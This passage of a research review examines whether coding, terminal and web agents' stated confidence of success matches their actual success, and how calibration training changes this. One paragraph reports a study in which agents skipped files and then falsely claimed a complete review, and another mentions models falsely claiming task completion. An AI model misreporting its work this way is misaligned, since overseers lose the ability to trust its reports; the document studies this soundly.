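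## Whether agents' stated confidence matches their success, and what training changes

People who delegate a task to an agent can rarely read its hidden states, but they can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. The answer is useful only if it reflects whatever the agent can detect about its own work.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence matches success for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changing an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. It could read the code but not run or change it. Before the attempt it saw only the task, during the attempt it saw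 the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change).

| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
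| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

(The figures for "before the work" and "looking for bugs" add the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate.)

After reviewing the patch, the agents predicted success at least twice as often as it occurred. During the work their estimates fell, and Claude's dropped below its actual success rate. But Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a falling estimate was not a sign that the run would fail. The estimates depended much more on when the researchers asked than on whether the attempt succeeded.

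The agents' confidence also did little to separate successful attempts from failed ones. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for reviews of the finished patch, and between 0.53 and 0.64 for estimates made before the work. Seeing the patch didn't help and may have hurt, although with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Each model tried each task only once, so even these modest scores could come from the models' ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones.

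One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser built on Chromium. Before starting, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because it would be hard to know the exact name of a Chromium setting without looking it up. After seeing a patch, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. The first agent had noticed that the coding task depended on a fact it might not know, while the reviewer did not treat this as a serious risk once the code looked plausible.

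### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. In a task from the Open Library website, a one-line patch added a field to the list of data to fetch. An ordinary reviewer gave this patch, which also failed, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25%.

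Bug-hunting reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering an overconfident agent's estimates will improve its calibration even if it finds no real bugs. To test whether the prompt also helped agents tell good patches from bad ones, the researchers compared how far estimates fell for each. GPT's fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. These differences suggest that looking for bugs gave Claude and Gemini some real information, but neither difference is statistically significant.

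Even when the estimates followed a search for bugs, they scored worse than always predicting each model's actual success rate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, compared with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the constant prediction.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded success with all three prompting methods it tested. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. Commitment can't be the whole explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues' agents gave similarly high estimates before anyone had attempted the task. Models also don't always favour their own work. In a small test, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively.

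### Newer models

All three models are now several releases old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, dates from November. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested more recent models: GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models at command-line tasks, and two small models with about 9 billion parameters. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts at each task. The table gives average predicted and actual success rates on two benchmarks. The predicted rates are calculated from the actual rates and the reported overconfidence.

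| Model | TBLite, predicted | TBLite, actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, mostly because it succeeded more often. On TBLite, the models' predictions differed by at most 9 percentage points, while their success rates differed by 31. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2 too would have done slightly better on TBLite by always stating its average success rate, which would have given it a Brier score of about 0.20 instead of 0.21.

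The models were better at judging finished attempts. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task one by one, then checked whether the highest-scoring attempt had succeeded. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B picked a successful attempt 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2 64.6%, compared with 42.0% for random choice and 85.0% for perfect choice. Knowing how hard a task was could not help, because each comparison was between attempts at the same task.

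This result is more encouraging than the one in *ReasonOps*, where models that reread their own reasoning could barely distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. Terminal runs contain error messages and test output, which give a judge evidence from outside the model. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study couldn't run the code, which may be why their rankings were so poor.

An agent can also mislead by misreporting what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked twelve agents to review sets of files and checked their final reports against records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.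 The agents could have reported accurately without estimating a probability, because their transcripts listed the files they had opened.

A model can become more honest about whether it completed a task without becoming more cautious about facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But when answering factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

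### How small errors compound

Long tasks leave many chances to fail. If a run has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of success is

P(success) = pⁿ

If a task takes twenty independent steps and the agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task without error is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. An agent that put each step at 99% would predict 82%, so overestimating each step by two points inflates the overall estimate by about 27 points. Agents may not reach their estimates this way, but a reviewer who finds every step convincing can easily overlook how much the small doubts add up.

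The steps in a real task are rarely independent, because a single misunderstanding of the task can spoil all of them. In an extreme case, an agent misunderstands 3% of its tasks, gets every step of those tasks wrong, and makes no errors on the rest. Its success rate is then 97% for whole runs as well as for individual steps.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent with a 3% error rate corrects four out of five errors, only 0.6% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing twenty steps rises from 54% to 89%. But some errors make recovery harder. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent picking the wrong tool early on. This mistake can corrupt everything that follows and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong answer.

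In other tasks, a failed step may not matter. Li and colleagues studied web-searching agents that often changed approach during a run. In one example, an agent searched for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% as it checked the details of a promising candidate, Francis L. Bartels. Multiplying the first four estimates together would have given a very low chance of success, although none of those searches had to work for the agent to find the answer.

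The same study suggests that stated confidence becomes useful once the agent has settled on an answer. Five open models stated their confidence at every step on three sets of difficult questions. Even 90% of the way through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.70, but stated confidence reached 0.85 at the final step. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. Li and colleagues found that retrying after a run ended with low confidence worked better than intervening during the run.

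This AUROC and those of Kaddour and colleagues are all pooled across tasks, so pooling alone doesn't explain why the web agents did so much better than the patch reviewers. One likely reason is that a web agent can check its answer against every clue in the question, while a patch reviewer that can't run the patch has no equally direct check.

### Calibration from the whole run

Zhang and colleagues predict an agent's success from the token probabilities of its completed run, without asking the agent. They compute 48 features, which describe how these probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, what they are in the first and last steps, and how long the run and its steps are. A logistic model, like the linear probes described earlier, turns the features into a probability of success. One version uses only the most useful features.

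This version outperformed agents' stated confidence on all three benchmarks in the main comparison. On SimpleQA's factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.752 and calibration error fell from 0.121 to 0.068. On GPQA's science questions, AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706 and calibration error fell from 0.454 to 0.102. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. There the method mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds, which the Brier score of 0.090 implies is roughly a tenth of the time.

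In the same comparison, the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence was more than five times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as on SimpleQA, while its AUROC was only slightly lower. Agents apparently don't lower their confidence nearly enough when questions get harder.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on one benchmark and tested it on others without retraining. The last two columns give the results of training on the test benchmark itself.

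| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, trained on test benchmark | ECE, trained on test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.792 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.031 |

Transfer between the two sets of factual questions worked as well as direct training. In the last row, the ranking transferred completely, but the probabilities became almost useless. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to different patterns of reasoning. Agents also succeed much more rarely on Humanity's Last Exam, and a model can't learn that lower rate from easier questions. The equal AUROCs suggest that this simpler explanation is the right one.

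The hardest test was GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tool use. With no training, the average token probability in the last step had an AUROC of 0.607. Training on factual questions raised this only to 0.620, and training on reasoning questions raised it to 0.619. Training on all seven other benchmarks gave 0.647, compared with 0.686 for training on GAIA itself.

The combined training produced the lowest calibration error on GAIA, 0.118, compared with 0.142 from direct training. But its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and the model trained on factual questions did worse than that, at 0.273. So varied training data helps with calibration, as it helped probes for truthfulness, but most of the information needed to find failures on GAIA did not transfer.

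### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train the agent to state better probabilities. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. With every action, the agent stated the probability c that it would eventually complete the task. When the attempt ended, the outcome Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each of these statements earned a Brier reward:

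reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is 1 minus the Brier score, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of success. For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time averages 0.76 by stating 0.6, but only 0.60 by stating 1.0. Four versions of the training used this reward or a variant that weighted successes and failures equally. They also included a small term that either discouraged probabilities near 0 and 1 or encouraged varied ones.

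The agent made six attempts at each task, and the training strengthened behaviour that did better than the average for the group:

advantage = (Y − average Y) + (reward − average reward)

If all six attempts fail, the first part is zero for every attempt, so the agent learns nothing from it. But an attempt that stated a confidence of 0.2 gets 0.96, while one that stated 0.5 gets only 0.75, so the agent learns to be less confident about that task. This happens from the first step onwards, before the attempts have had time to differ much.

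The table compares the agent before training with the range of results for the four versions. The AUROCs use only the first three steps, because failed runs last longer and an agent could otherwise score well just by lowering its confidence as a run goes on.

| ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
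| Average stated confidence | 0.475 | 0.082 to 0.163 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| AUROC within tasks | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

As Hathidara points out, the agent could have achieved much of the fall in calibration error, from 0.42 to below 0.12, by learning to state low numbers, because only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating 0.057 would have given a Brier score of about 0.054, which matches the worst of the four trained versions and is only 0.01 worse than the best. The rise in pooled AUROC is better evidence of improvement, because a uniform drop in confidence couldn't produce it. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts also rose, from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training did not make the agent less successful.

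The gain came mainly from predicting earlier which tasks the agent would fail. At the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, but within-task AUROC stayed at chance. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps did not improve significantly either, though only 7 to 13 tasks had both the successes and failures needed to compare it before and after training.

TextWorld, another text game, was an exception. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the whole run. Every attempt at a task starts from the same description, so the first-step improvement probably comes from the agent's judgement of the first action it chose. The agent also succeeded in 26.2% of attempts, up from 14.6%, and it may have learned which opening moves work.

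### Does training reveal a signal or create one?

Even before training, the model's outputs contained some information about whether it would succeed. In recordings from ALFWorld, TextWorld and the shopping environment WebShop, the untrained model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. In the live ALFWorld runs, the untrained agent also ranked tasks well by likelihood of success over the first three steps. Training could improve such an agent's reports just by teaching it to state the information already present in its other outputs.

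The first step is harder to explain. The untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks when Hathidara had it always choose its most probable output. Its hidden states may already have separated these tasks, as Ruan and colleagues' probes did in similar games after one round. But training also showed the agent which tasks it kept failing, so it could have learned from experience to separate them. Training a probe on the original model's hidden states at the first step would help decide between the two explanations.

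In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence came to track their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked their consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one answer over the rest. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to new datasets, while the ability to track accuracy developed later and did not carry over.

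Training may quickly teach a model to report a preference it already has among possible answers, then slowly teach it where it tends to be wrong. Only the first would help much on an unfamiliar task, but the reported preference would not reveal errors the model makes consistently.

This limits what training on facts is likely to do for agents. Xi and colleagues improved stated confidence on mathematics by training on trivia, but nobody seems to have tested such training on agents' runs. The closest evidence is the small gain on GAIA, which is indirect because Zhang and colleagues used token probabilities rather than stated confidence, and took them from runs in which agents could use tools even for factual questions. If Yax and colleagues' result extends to agents, training on facts should help an agent to state low confidence when it could easily take any of several approaches. It would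 do little for Qwen3.5-9B on the task where the model stated 88% confidence and failed 32 times, if the model took the same wrong approach each time.
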